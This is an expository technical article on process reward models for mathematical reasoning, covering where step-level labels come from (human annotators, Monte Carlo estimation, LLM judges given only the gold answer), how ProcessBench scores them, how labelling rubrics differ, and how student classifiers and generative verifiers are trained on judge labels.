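# Training step-level reward models on labels from a judge that knows only the final answer

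## Models that score reasoning steps and where their labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) scores the correctness of each step in a written solution to a problem. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where language models solve problems more reliably when they write out their working. Training a PRM requires a large number of steps already labelled "right" or "wrong", and these labels are expensive. One cheap way to get them is to have a strong language model, the teacher judge, label the steps using the correct final answer but no worked solution. A smaller model, the student, then learns to reproduce the labels.

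The vocabulary is easiest to pick up from an example. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and who goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? Slightly shortened, the model's solution runs:

- Step 1: He goes out 3 times a day and uses 2 masks each time, so 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
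- Step 2: There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 masks.
- Final answer: 12.

A written solution like this, divided into numbered steps and ending in a final answer, is a *trace*, and the model that wrote it is the *solver*. The *gold answer* is the final answer recorded as correct in the dataset, here 12, without a derivation. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to the whole trace. It usually learns from traces that a program has marked by comparing the final answer with the gold answer, so it should score this one high. A PRM should score step 1 high and step 2 low, because there are not two days in a day. This is a *flawed but correct trace*, meaning that the final answer is right but at least one step is wrong or unjustified.

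Uesato and colleagues picked the example because it was bad, but the failure was not rare. The solver was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and it was rewarded only for a right final answer. Human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of its right-answer traces, compared with 11.4% for a solver trained to imitate complete human solutions, although the two got about equally many final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). The trace figures are rough, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters have to object to a trace and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough.

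### What step scores are for

The obvious use of step scores is to find the mistake in a solution. A pupil with a wrong answer wants to know which line to fix, and one score for the whole page doesn't show that.

Another use is best-of-N selection, in which the solver writes N traces for the same problem and the one with the highest score is kept. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested this at OpenAI on recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 traces for each question. They computed the PRM's score for a trace by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The PRM picked a trace with the right final answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote among the final answers. They attributed the PRM's advantage to credit assignment. On hard problems most traces contain an error somewhere,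 so a model learns very little from being told that a trace is wrong and much more from being told where the error is.

Finally, step scores can serve as the reward when training a solver, so that lucky guesses are no longer rewarded. In *PRIME* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter solver reached an average accuracy of 37.12% when the reward depended only on the final answer, and 41.70% when it also required sound reasoning. A 120-billion-parameter general model checked the reasoning. PRMs are appealing partly because a much smaller model might be able to do this.

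### Two questions under one name

People use the word "reward" both for whether a reasoning step is correct and for how likely the solver is to succeed after writing it, and the two can be very different.

The second quantity is the *value* of a prefix, where the prefix is the steps so far:

V(s₁ … sₜ) = P(the solver reaches the gold answer | the problem and steps s₁ … sₜ)

In the face-mask problem, step 2 is wrong, but its value is close to 1 because it contains the number 12, which the solver will almost certainly report. A correct step can also have a low value. Lightman and colleagues print a problem that asks for a simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their solver got right about once in a thousand attempts. One successful trace begins with the remark that 100 degrees is not a special angle and that some identities will be needed. This is correct, but the value at that point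 is presumably still tiny. With a stronger solver, the value of the same opening would be higher, though the step would be no more correct.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish PRMs, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the same strict definition but note that some of the literature defines PRMs as something like value functions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines PRMs by the format of their training labels, so a model trained on one label per step is a PRM even if the labels come from continuing the solution and checking how it ends. Because usage varies, one has to look at where a PRM's labels came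 from to tell whether it evaluates the current step or predicts future success.

Even instructions to human annotators slightly mix a step's correctness with its prospects of leading to the correct solution. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first "major mistake", defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. The second criterion is about prospects. Lightman and colleagues had a "positive" label for correct steps that make progress and a "neutral" label for correct steps that don't. They counted neutral steps as correct, but this choice made little difference to their results.

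On easy mathematics, the distinction matters little in practice. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that an ORM trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but agreed with its outcome training labels on only 77%. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that the result may be specific to problems where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. On harder problems, wrong steps lead to right answers more often.

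### Who marks the steps, and what they have to go on

The first step labels came from people. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave annotators a grade-school word problem, the dataset's own worked solution and a trace, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 traces. Lightman and colleagues then built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 traces for 12,000 competition problems. They screened labellers with 30 test questions, admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time, and continued to include test questions afterwards. Human labelling takes skilled work, which has to be repeated for every new kind of problem.

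The labellers of PRM800K, the best-known dataset of human step labels, had the gold answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues feared that a reference solution would bias labellers towards one path, and thought the final answer could sometimes help them correct their own misunderstandings. A model judge given only the gold answer therefore has the same reference information as these labellers.

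*Monte Carlo estimation* labels steps without a judge reading them. A program cuts the trace off after a given step, has a solver complete it several times, and labels the step by how often the completions reach the gold answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step. In one version they labeled a step correct if any of the eight succeeded, and in another they used the fraction that did. The procedure estimates value, whatever the labels are called. Its drawback is computing time, since at eight completions per step, a trace of eight steps needs 64 further completions.

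A *judge with no reference* is a language model that gets only the problem and the trace. Zhang and colleagues had one check each paragraph in turn and stop at the first error. This takes a single pass over the trace and works on problems with no recorded answer. But the judge has to determine what is correct without a reference, so its mathematical ability limits the quality of its labels. Gadetsky and colleagues also start from a language model with no reference, but they use the probabilities it assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step instead of a written verdict.

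An *outcome-conditioned judge* also gets the gold answer, but still no derivation. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) labelled traces this way for 2,500 problems, using 14 models as solvers. When a dataset already lists its answers, using this judge costs almost no more than using one with no reference. The method needs a final answer that someone can write down and trust, so it excludes tasks such as proofs.

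The best-informed labeller is a *reference-guided judge*, which also gets a reference derivation or a list of required intermediate claims. The same paper has such a judge and annotates 150 problems with "reasoning skeletons", each a list of 2 to 10 assertions that a correct solution has to establish. People designed the skeletons, so every additional problem needs more expert writing. The judge accepts paraphrases, but a trace may reach the answer by a route that the skeleton's author never thought of, so the worry that Lightman and colleagues had about human labellers seems to apply here too.

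Monte Carlo estimation and the outcome-conditioned judge both depend on the gold answer. In Monte Carlo estimation, a program checks the final answer of each completion against it. With the outcome-conditioned judge, the prompt includes the gold answer, and the judge may use it well, badly or not at all.

### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Comparing PRMs whose labels come from such different sources requires traces whose errors, if any, are known. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 such traces, written by twelve solvers. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The task is to output the number of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. A step can be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a missing justification.

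The benchmark marks only the first wrong step because there is no clear answer to whether later steps that build on an error are correct. For example, a solver might write x = 2 when x is really 3, then do valid algebra with the 2.

ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. Three of them marked each trace, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. This process eliminated about 30% of the traces. The annotators reported hesitating when they were unsure how to approach a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. ProcessBench therefore compares PRMs with the verdicts of people who had more information than an outcome-conditioned judge, which knows only the final answer.

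The benchmark was designed so that half of its traces had right final answers. Of these, 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, still contained a wrong step. On Omni-MATH, a right answer was therefore not reliable evidence that the steps were right.

The benchmark's headline number is an F1 score. Let *a* be the accuracy on traces that contain an error, where only the exact position of the first error counts as a hit, and let *b* be the accuracy on error-free traces. F1 is their harmonic mean:

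F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored a = 48.0 and b = 90.1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6, whereas the ordinary average is about 69. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score. The reason for using it is clearest for a model that outputs −1 for every trace, which has a = 0 and b = 100. Its ordinary average is 50, but its F1 is 0.

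This PRM has an F1 of 62.6. It rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses or misplaces the first error in more than half of the faulty traces. A model with 62.6% accuracy on both correct and faulty traces would have the same F1 but behave quite differently, so it is useful to look at the two accuracies separately.

A PRM outputs probabilities, so identifying an error also requires a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets it at 0.5 and takes the first step below that as the predicted error. In its comparison, a PRM trained on large-scale step annotations had the best overall result. All of these scores are for mathematics, and PRMs do not seem to perform as well in other domains. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tested PRMs on steps in logical and scientific reasoning, where they generally scored below 30%, far lower than on ProcessBench.

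## How a judge that knows only the final answer labels each step

Zheng and colleagues print the full prompt, about a page long, for their outcome-conditioned judge, which they ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt gives the model the role of a reviewer of mathematical solutions and has slots for the problem, the steps of the trace and the gold answer. It also includes a warning that the trace may reach a different answer from the gold one.

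The judge has two jobs:

1. Assess each step for correctness, necessity and logical consistency.
2. Compare the answer that the steps lead to with the gold answer. If the two agree, "then pass". If they disagree, some of the steps may be wrong, so go back over the assessments and update them.

The judge must not solve the problem, even if it notices that the trace's answer is wrong, and it must not add or remove steps. For each step, it returns the step's number, its exact text, a score of 0 or 1, and a reason that quotes key points from the problem, the answer or the step. The exact text lets a program match each score to its step.

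The output has no field for the judge's assessments before the comparison or its verdict on whether the answers matched, so readers can't tell how many labels changed in the re-check. The prompt also has no rule for combining the three criteria into one score. The natural reading is that a step must meet all three to earn a 1, but a judge might still give a 1 to a step that is useless but otherwise fine.

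The judge does both jobs in a single call, so it can already see the gold answer when it makes its first assessments. *ChainUQ* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust a language model's answer, splits the work between two prompts instead. The first includes the gold conclusion and is used only to check whether the model's conclusion matches it. The second leaves out the gold conclusion and is used to check whether each step is consistent with the question, the supporting passages and the model's own conclusion. The split is meant to keep the step labels from simply repeating whether the final answer was right, which the single prompt does nothing to prevent.

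### Reviewing without solving

The ban on solving the problem presumably keeps the judge from writing its own solution and then grading the trace by how closely the two match. But the ban is hard to follow, because checking a step often requires some solving.

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur et al., 2026) imposes the same ban on a judge that has a full reference solution. The judge extracts two to six checkpoints from the reference and decides whether a step establishes, supports or contradicts any of them. The ban does little harm there because the reference already contains the work, whereas an outcome-conditioned judge has only one checkpoint, the final answer.

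Xiang and colleagues also measured how much a reference solution helps a judge score whole mathematics traces. The average of a 4-billion-parameter judge's false-positive and false-negative rates was 17.8% with the right reference and 39.2% with no reference. They didn't test a judge that had only the final answer, but its average error rate would probably fall between those two.

### Only wrong answers get a second look

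In the prompt of Zheng and colleagues, the judge re-checks only when the two answers disagree, which directs the extra effort to traces that must contain an error. If every step is true and follows from what came before, the final answer must be right. A mismatch therefore proves that something went wrong on the way, provided that the gold answer is correct and the judge has compared the two properly. A trace can still contain an error when the answers match, as the face-mask problem showed.

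The drawback is that traces that reach the right answer through faulty steps never get the re-check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge's first assessment misses 20% of faulty steps and that a re-check catches half of the misses. Then 10% of the faulty steps in wrong-answer traces keep a score of 1, compared with 20% in right-answer traces.

It could be worse than that, because "pass" is ambiguous, as is the wording in the Chinese version of the prompt. It might mean that the judge should move on and leave its assessments as they are. In that case, sound steps that the judge wrongly marked 0 would also keep that score when the final answer is right, because the judge doesn't recheck them. "Pass" might instead mean that the trace passes. A judge that read it this way could clear the steps it had already marked down, and every faulty step in a trace with a right answer would then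 score 1.

The re-check can itself introduce wrong labels. A mismatch shows that the solution contains an error but not where, which pushes the judge to mark some step as wrong. If the real error is subtle, the judge may instead mark a correct step that merely looks odd.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *SCOPE-RL* and inspect only the right answers. They use step labels as part of the reward for training a solver. A program checks the final answer, and a trace with a wrong one gets a reward of zero and no step labels. A judge then labels the steps of the remaining traces, which are the ones that get no second look under the other prompt. This makes sense for their purpose, because the wrong answers have already been penalised and the judge only needs to determine which of the right ones were well reasoned. A dataset for training a PRM, however, needs reliable labels on both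 kinds of trace.

### What the judge needs in order to check each criterion

The prompt defines a step as *correct* if its statement agrees with the problem and with mathematical facts. To check this, the judge has to understand the problem, redo the arithmetic and know the relevant theorems. The gold answer is enough to check the last step, where the judge only has to compare two answers, and substituting it can sometimes help with earlier steps. Suppose a problem asks for the number that gives 11 when you triple it and subtract 4, and the solver writes 3x + 4 = 11. The gold answer is 5, and 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, so the equation is wrong. But substitution can show that a step is wrong, not that it is correct. The equation x + 6 = 11 holds for x = 5 even though it has nothing to do with the problem. Many steps also don't mention the unknown, so there is nothing to substitute.

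A step is *necessary* if it helps to solve the problem. To label it, the judge has to identify which later steps use it. The gold answer helps most when the trace's final answer matches it, because the judge can then work backwards from that answer to the steps it depends on. When the trace's answer is wrong, the judge has to work out how a good solution might have used the step, which comes close to solving the problem.

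Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider the distinction between essential and redundant steps inherently noisy in incorrect responses. Their method for making solvers less long-winded, *ATTNPO*, therefore treats the two kinds of step differently only in correct responses.

A step is *logically consistent* if its reasoning is self-consistent. To assess this, the judge needs the earlier steps and the ability to tell whether one statement follows from another. The gold answer provides almost no information about any particular inference, because an inference is valid or invalid regardless of the final number. If the solution's final answer differs from the gold answer, the judge can conclude that the solution contains an error, but not which step contains it.

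Self-consistency is also a weak standard, because a step can be free of contradictions and still not follow from anything before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. A true statement without support is an error by that definition, but it could still meet the prompt's three criteria of being correct, necessary and self-consistent.

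As worded, the prompt's criteria refer to the problem, mathematical facts and the step's own logic, and the gold answer is used only in the comparison. This differs from a caption in which Zheng and colleagues describe the prompt as checking steps solely by their consistency with the gold answer. The wording doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro keeps the criteria and the comparison separate in practice.

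### The same bad inference with two different answers

Let x and y be non-negative numbers with x + y = 10. One problem asks for the largest possible value of xy, and another asks for the largest possible value of x² + y². A solver handles both in the same way:

- Step 1: Swapping x and y changes nothing, so by symmetry the maximum is at x = y.
- Step 2: Since x + y = 10, this means x = y = 5.
- Step 3: The maximum is 5 × 5 = 25 (in the first problem), or 5² + 5² = 50 (in the second).

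The solver's answer of 25 for xy is right. Substituting y = 10 − x gives xy = 25 − (x − 5)², which is largest at x = 5. The answer of 50 for x² + y² is wrong because it is the minimum. The expression equals (x + y)² − 2xy = 100 − 2xy, so it is largest when xy is smallest. That happens when one number is 0 and the other is 10, which gives a maximum of 100.

Step 1 is a bad inference in both problems. Symmetry guarantees that if (a, b) is a best pair, then (b, a) is too. This implies a = b only when there is a single best pair, because (a, b) and (b, a) must then be the same pair. The only best pair for xy is (5, 5), but x² + y² has two, (10, 0) and (0, 10). The solver didn't check whether there was only one best pair in either problem.

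Suppose the outcome-conditioned judge receives both traces. In the xy trace, the claim in step 1 is true and doesn't contradict itself, and the rest of the solution depends on it. A careful judge might still reject the step because symmetry alone isn't enough to justify the claim. If the judge accepts it, nothing later in the trace will change that label, because the final answer, 25, matches the gold answer.

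With x² + y², the judge may overlook the same flaw at first, since arguments from symmetry are common and often valid. But 50 doesn't match the gold answer of 100, so the judge has to recheck the steps. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is right, which leaves step 1 as the likely source of the error. The judge can also look for a pair that gives 100, try 10 and 0, and see that the maximum is not at x = y. It therefore labels step 1 with a 0.

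The judge has now labeled the same sentence 1 in one trace and 0 in the other. Both labels are right if they record whether the step's claim is true, because the maximum is at x = y in one problem but not in the other. If they record whether the step is justified, the 1 is wrong. ProcessBench and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* both count a missing justification as an error, so by either definition step 1 would be an error in both traces. The prompt's correctness criterion is about truth, and its logical consistency criterion is too loose to settle whether an unjustified step should be labeled 0.

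Unlike the gold answer, a reference derivation could help the judge detect that the first trace never establishes why the best pair is unique. The judge could do this if it had a list of required claims that included xy = 25 − (x − 5)² or any other reason for the uniqueness.

### Good, OK and bad steps

Other labelling prompts define their labels differently, and the differences matter most for steps that contain no outright error. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, labelled traces for multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and chemistry. Their judge was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and it had the gold answer. Their instructions also mention a reference explanation, but the template they print for the question itself has no slot for one. The judge uses three grades:

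- *Good*: correct, easy to verify, in keeping with the earlier steps, and a reasonable direction to try, even if it later turns out to be the wrong one.
- *OK*: correct and verifiable, but redundant or only a small advance.
- *Bad*: incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic, or a step that leads into dead ends, circles or unreasonable approaches.

By definition, a step that contradicts the gold answer is incorrect. This rule affects earlier steps in multiple-choice questions than in mathematics, because solvers often work by elimination. If the gold answer is C, the judge can mark "so C is out" as incorrect without finding the flaw in the argument. A confused argument is also more likely to reach the gold answer by luck in multiple-choice questions, because it has to end on one of a few options.

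The verifiability requirement is unusual because it counts a true step as bad if confirming it takes a long calculation. The solver therefore has to show its work, and the judge doesn't have to solve anything substantial. But the requirement doesn't rule out the symmetry step, because anyone can confirm with a line of algebra that xy is largest at x = y, even though the solver's reason for the claim is poor.

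The judge reports only the position of the earliest bad step, or −1 if there is none. Zeng and colleagues then label every earlier step 1, label the bad step −1 and discard the steps after it. Good and OK steps get the same label, so the student's training data doesn't distinguish them. The OK grade is still useful because it lets the judge grade a harmless remark as something other than "bad". Zheng and colleagues' prompt has no such grade, so if their judge applies the necessity criterion strictly, it gives "let us restate the problem" a 0, the same score it would give a false theorem.

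### Necessary and redundant steps

Nie and colleagues use a prompt whose labels mark which steps a shorter solution could omit. They needed steps of both kinds to test whether parts of a solver's internal attention mechanism respond to the difference. Their judges get the problem and the trace and are told that the trace's final answer is correct, which amounts to having the gold answer.

A *necessary* step advances the solution, whether by planning, calculating, recalling a relevant fact or stating the final answer. A *redundant* step doesn't advance it, for example because it re-checks a correct result, derives the answer again by another method, or contains false statements and makes no progress. A step is *uncertain* if it mixes necessary and redundant content, or if it is reasonable exploration off the main line of the solution.

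These labels can't serve as correctness labels, because "redundant" covers both false statements and true but unnecessary ones. They are still evidence of how hard it is to judge whether a step is necessary. Nie and colleagues chose 300 problems that a small solver got right at least seven times out of eight. They avoided harder problems because exploration there can look redundant and still contribute to the solution. They had three strong models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label each step using about a page of definitions, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. Before that filtering, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.64 on traces from one solver and 0.59 on traces from another.

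That agreement is moderate, even though the problems were easy, the answers were right and the definitions were detailed. Zheng and colleagues' prompt defines necessity in one sentence and is also used on harder problems and wrong answers, so the necessity part of its labels is probably less consistent.

### Dead ends, checks and self-corrections

Many current solvers write long traces in which they try an approach, drop it, check a result and correct themselves. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, wrote labelling rules for such traces. Their judge, OpenAI's o1, gets the problem, the steps and the gold answer, and gives a 0 to any step with an error in it. Two rules cover what happens after an error:

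- *Error propagation*: a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or trying something new, gets a 0.
- *Error cessation*: a step that corrects the earlier error, or introduces a new and correct approach, gets a 1.

An 11-step trace illustrates the rules. The question is which of five runners had the second highest average speed. Steps 1 to 4 set up the problem and get a 1. In step 5 the solver calculates Briana's speed, 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, as 0.625 instead of 1.6 because it divides time by distance. Step 6 ranks the runners using the wrong speed and puts Carla second, and step 7 repeats the ranking. In step 8 the solver tries to check its calculations but makes the same mistake and declares everything correct. Steps 5 to 8 all get a 0. In step 9 the solver notices the mistake, recalculates and puts Briana second. Step 10 lists the speeds again, and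 step 11 gives the answer. Steps 9 to 11 all get a 1.

The table compares how the four sets of instructions treat steps like these. Some entries are interpretations, because the prompts don't cover every case.

| Kind of step | Zheng and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remark that adds nothing | 0 if the judge insists on necessity | 1 | redundant | 1 |
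| Check that confirms a right result | 0 if the judge insists on necessity | 1 | redundant | 1 |
| Sound attempt that leads nowhere | depends on how the judge reads necessity | good by one clause, bad by another | uncertain | 1 |
| Step that builds on an earlier error | no rule | discarded | redundant | 0 |
| Step that corrects an earlier error | no rule | discarded | necessary | 1 |

If a label is meant to measure whether a step is correct, a sound step should get a 1 even if it leads to a dead end. Everything in it is true, and the solver couldn't have known that it would lead nowhere. Marking it down in hindsight grades its chance of leading to the right answer, which is a different quantity. The definitions in *VersaPRM* conflict on this point. They count a step in the wrong direction as good if it was logical to try, but a step that leads to a dead end as bad.

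The judge has to label a check by its content rather than reward every check. In the runners' trace, step 10 confirms a right result and deserves its 1, even though a shorter solution could leave it out. Step 8 is also a check, but it gets a 0 because it confirms a wrong result.

The main disagreement is over how to label self-corrections. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, like ProcessBench, labels prefixes and doesn't judge steps after the first error individually. A prefix is faulty if it contains any error, so every longer prefix is faulty too. In the runners' trace, everything from step 5 to the end would count as faulty, including the correct answer. Under error cessation, the label applies to the individual step, and step 9 is labeled good.

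The two approaches give the same labels up to and including the first error, so the choice between them doesn't matter for finding that error, but it does for ranking long traces. Prefix labels don't distinguish a solver that corrects its error and reaches a usable solution from one that never corrects it. Error cessation, however, requires the judge to decide whether a later step no longer depends on the error, which can be difficult when the solver changes course without stating the change.

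Monte Carlo estimation has the opposite problem with self-correction. A solver continuing from step 5 may well correct the wrong division and reach the right answer, and the division then gets a good label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to look for continuations that succeeded only because a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one.

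A test by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the rules for later steps matter in practice. They measured how often three existing PRMs classified traces with right final answers as correct. Accuracy fell from 98% to 88%, from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27% when the traces contained errors that the solver had corrected, compared with traces without errors. But the test counts a corrected solution as correct, and rejecting one is partly justified for a PRM built to find the first error.

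In a more direct ablation, they trained one PRM on all the labels and another on the same traces cut off after the first error, then used each to choose among 64 solutions per problem. The PRM trained on all the labels scored 79.2% on 500 competition problems, and the one trained on truncated traces scored 78.0%. On 30 harder problems, the scores were 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem. When they added traces to make up for the lost labels, the truncated version matched the full one on the 500 problems. The labels after the first error therefore seem to be useful mostly because they provide more training signal per trace.

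Under another rule in their prompt, the last step gets a 1 if its answer matches the gold answer and a 0 if it doesn't. This rule can conflict with error propagation. Suppose the face-mask solver had stated its answer of 12 in a separate third step. Error propagation would give that step a 0 because it builds on the claim that there are two days in a day, but the final-step rule would give it a 1 because the answer is right. The label on the last step is in effect an outcome label. Yang and colleagues also use the PRM's score for the last step as the score for the whole trace when they choose among solutions, so their student functions partly as an outcome reward model.

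The prompt of Zheng and colleagues has no rules for scoring steps that come after an error. In the x² + y² problem, step 2 ("Since x + y = 10, this means x = y = 5") is a valid deduction from a false premise, so a judge could defend either score. The gap may matter less here than it would elsewhere, because they told their solvers to put their raw thinking in one part of the output and a clean list of numbered steps in another. If the solvers complied, most of the dead ends and self-corrections stayed out of the numbered steps.

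### What one bit leaves out

A step can meet or fail each of three criteria, so there are eight possible patterns. If a step must meet all three to get a 1, the other seven patterns get a 0. A 0 may then mean that the step is false, true but useless, or true and useful but badly argued.

Requiring each step to be necessary affects the score of the whole trace, which Zheng and colleagues calculate by averaging the step labels and multiplying by 10. Suppose two traces each have ten steps, seven of which are fine. The other three are harmless repetitions in one trace and false statements in the other. If the judge requires each step to be necessary, both traces score 7.

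Keeping the labels apart makes it possible to weigh them differently. The judge in Liu and colleagues' method assigns each step to one of five categories: useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error. Only useful steps add to the reward. For each of the other categories k, let r_k be the fraction of steps that fall into it and λ_k a penalty weight below 1. The reward, before a further adjustment for length, is

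(fraction of useful steps) × ∏ₖ (1 − λ_k r_k)

With made-up weights of 0.2 for redundant steps and 0.8 for errors, the trace with three repetitions scores 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.658, and the trace with three false statements scores 0.7 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.532. The two traces had the same score when each step had only a one-bit label.

A PRM can also predict the types of error itself. The model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) first estimates separately whether a step is free of mathematical errors and whether it is consistent with the question and the earlier steps. It then uses these results in a second pass to score the step. Training it requires labels that distinguish the two kinds of error, which a dataset that labels each step only 0 or 1 doesn't have.

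The judge's written reasons can preserve some information that the score loses, such as that a step is true but irrelevant. However, they are free text, and the prompt doesn't require the judge to name the criterion that a step failed.

Zheng and colleagues gave their human graders a stricter rubric. It has separate deductions for redundancy, an early error and insufficient rigour, and one of its examples of insufficient rigour is a missing justification for why a solution is optimal. A grader using it could deduct marks for the symmetry argument in both problems, even though one of the answers is right.

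## Training the student model on the judge's labels

Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM on 2,500 problems from five existing collections: DeepMath, OmniThought, MiroMind, LIMO and NuminaMath. The 14 solvers wrote 35,000 traces, which works out at one per solver for each problem, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the steps. After discarding malformed outputs, the team used the remaining instances, about 33,000, to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. The loss was cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the judge's label a low probability.

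The filter checked only the format and removed about 6% of the data. If Gemini 3 Pro labeled a sound step as 0 in a well-formed output, the wrong label went into the training set.

In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues say instead that they trained the PRM on their human-written reasoning skeletons. The methods section is probably the accurate account, because it is more specific and fits the prompt they print.

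### The student needs the gold answer too

The student's input contains the gold answer as well as the problem, so nobody can use it as intended when the answer is unknown. That rules out best-of-N selection on a new exam question and steering a solver through an unsolved problem. When the answer is known, best-of-N selection hardly needs a PRM, because a program can compare each final answer with the gold one.

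The student is still useful for problems with recorded answers, where it can find solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps, or supply rewards for training a solver. For other problems, one could leave the answer slot empty, but the student was never trained with an empty slot, so there is little reason to trust its scores.

The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, read the whole trace before it labelled any step. In Zheng and colleagues' formula for the student, the label of step *i* depends on the problem, the gold answer and the steps up to *i*, but not on later steps.

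### A classifier that scores the end of each step

The simplest student is a classifier. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a program inserts a special marker after each step and the model outputs a score at each marker. The model is a causal language model, which processes text from left to right, so each score can depend only on the problem and the steps before that marker. This suits a PRM that must score a solution while a solver is still writing it.

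Let yₜ be the teacher's label for step t, and pₜ the student's probability that the label is 1. The loss for a trace is

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

If the label is 1, the step adds 0.11 to the loss when the student predicts 0.9 and 1.61 when it predicts 0.2. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

Some classifiers have an extra output layer that produces pₜ. Others use the model's ordinary vocabulary and take the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this second kind a direct generative PRM. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds as classifiers because neither gives a reason for its score.

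A classifier takes little compute to run because it scores every step in one pass over the trace. But it learns from only one bit per step. If the judge rejected a step because of a sign error in the second line, the label is 0 and doesn't include the reason, so the classifier has to learn what was wrong from thousands of other rejected steps.

### A verifier that writes a reason first

A generative verifier writes an analysis of the step and then gives its verdict. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 7 billion parameters. Its analysis covers the earlier steps, the current step's aim and where its data come from, whether the step fits with what came before, and the calculation. Its verdict is "yes" or "no".

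Let w₁ … wₘ be the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the analysis followed by the verdict. The loss for step i is

L = −Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | problem, s₁ … sᵢ, w₁ … wⱼ₋₁)

The loss is again cross-entropy, but it now covers every token in the analysis and the verdict. If the analysis has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict is one of 201 terms in the loss. The student mostly learns to imitate the teacher's analyses, so the quality of those analyses matters a great deal.

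She et al. used human labels to check the teacher's analyses. The teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote four analyses for each case from PRM800K, and the team kept only those whose verdict agreed with the human label. That left about 289,000 training examples. The student trained on them had an average F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a classifier of the same size trained directly on PRM800K. (She et al. report 58.5 for the classifier, but the scores in their table for the four parts of the benchmark average 56.5.)

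The student did better than its teacher, which scored 58.0 when prompted as a judge. A likely reason is that the filter removed many of the teacher's mistakes before the student trained on them. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the student's score for each step was an average over ten sampled analyses.

She and colleagues then added a second stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of analyses of the same step. One analysis in each pair reaches the human verdict and the other doesn't, and the training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The average F1 rose to 70.4. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, the student became better at finding errors, and its accuracy on faulty traces rose from 40.1% to 55.5%. But it also reported more errors that weren't there, and its accuracy on error-free traces fell from 75.5% to 65.6%.

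A small dataset can be enough if the analyses are good. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 analyses, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Each analysis covered a whole series of steps, and they kept it only if every verdict matched the human label in PRM800K. Together the analyses used about 8,000 step labels. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on them beat a classifier built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 PRM800K labels.

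Khalifa and colleagues also discarded analyses that ran too long. Before fine-tuning, their judges often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. The team reduced these failures mainly by training on examples that didn't contain them.

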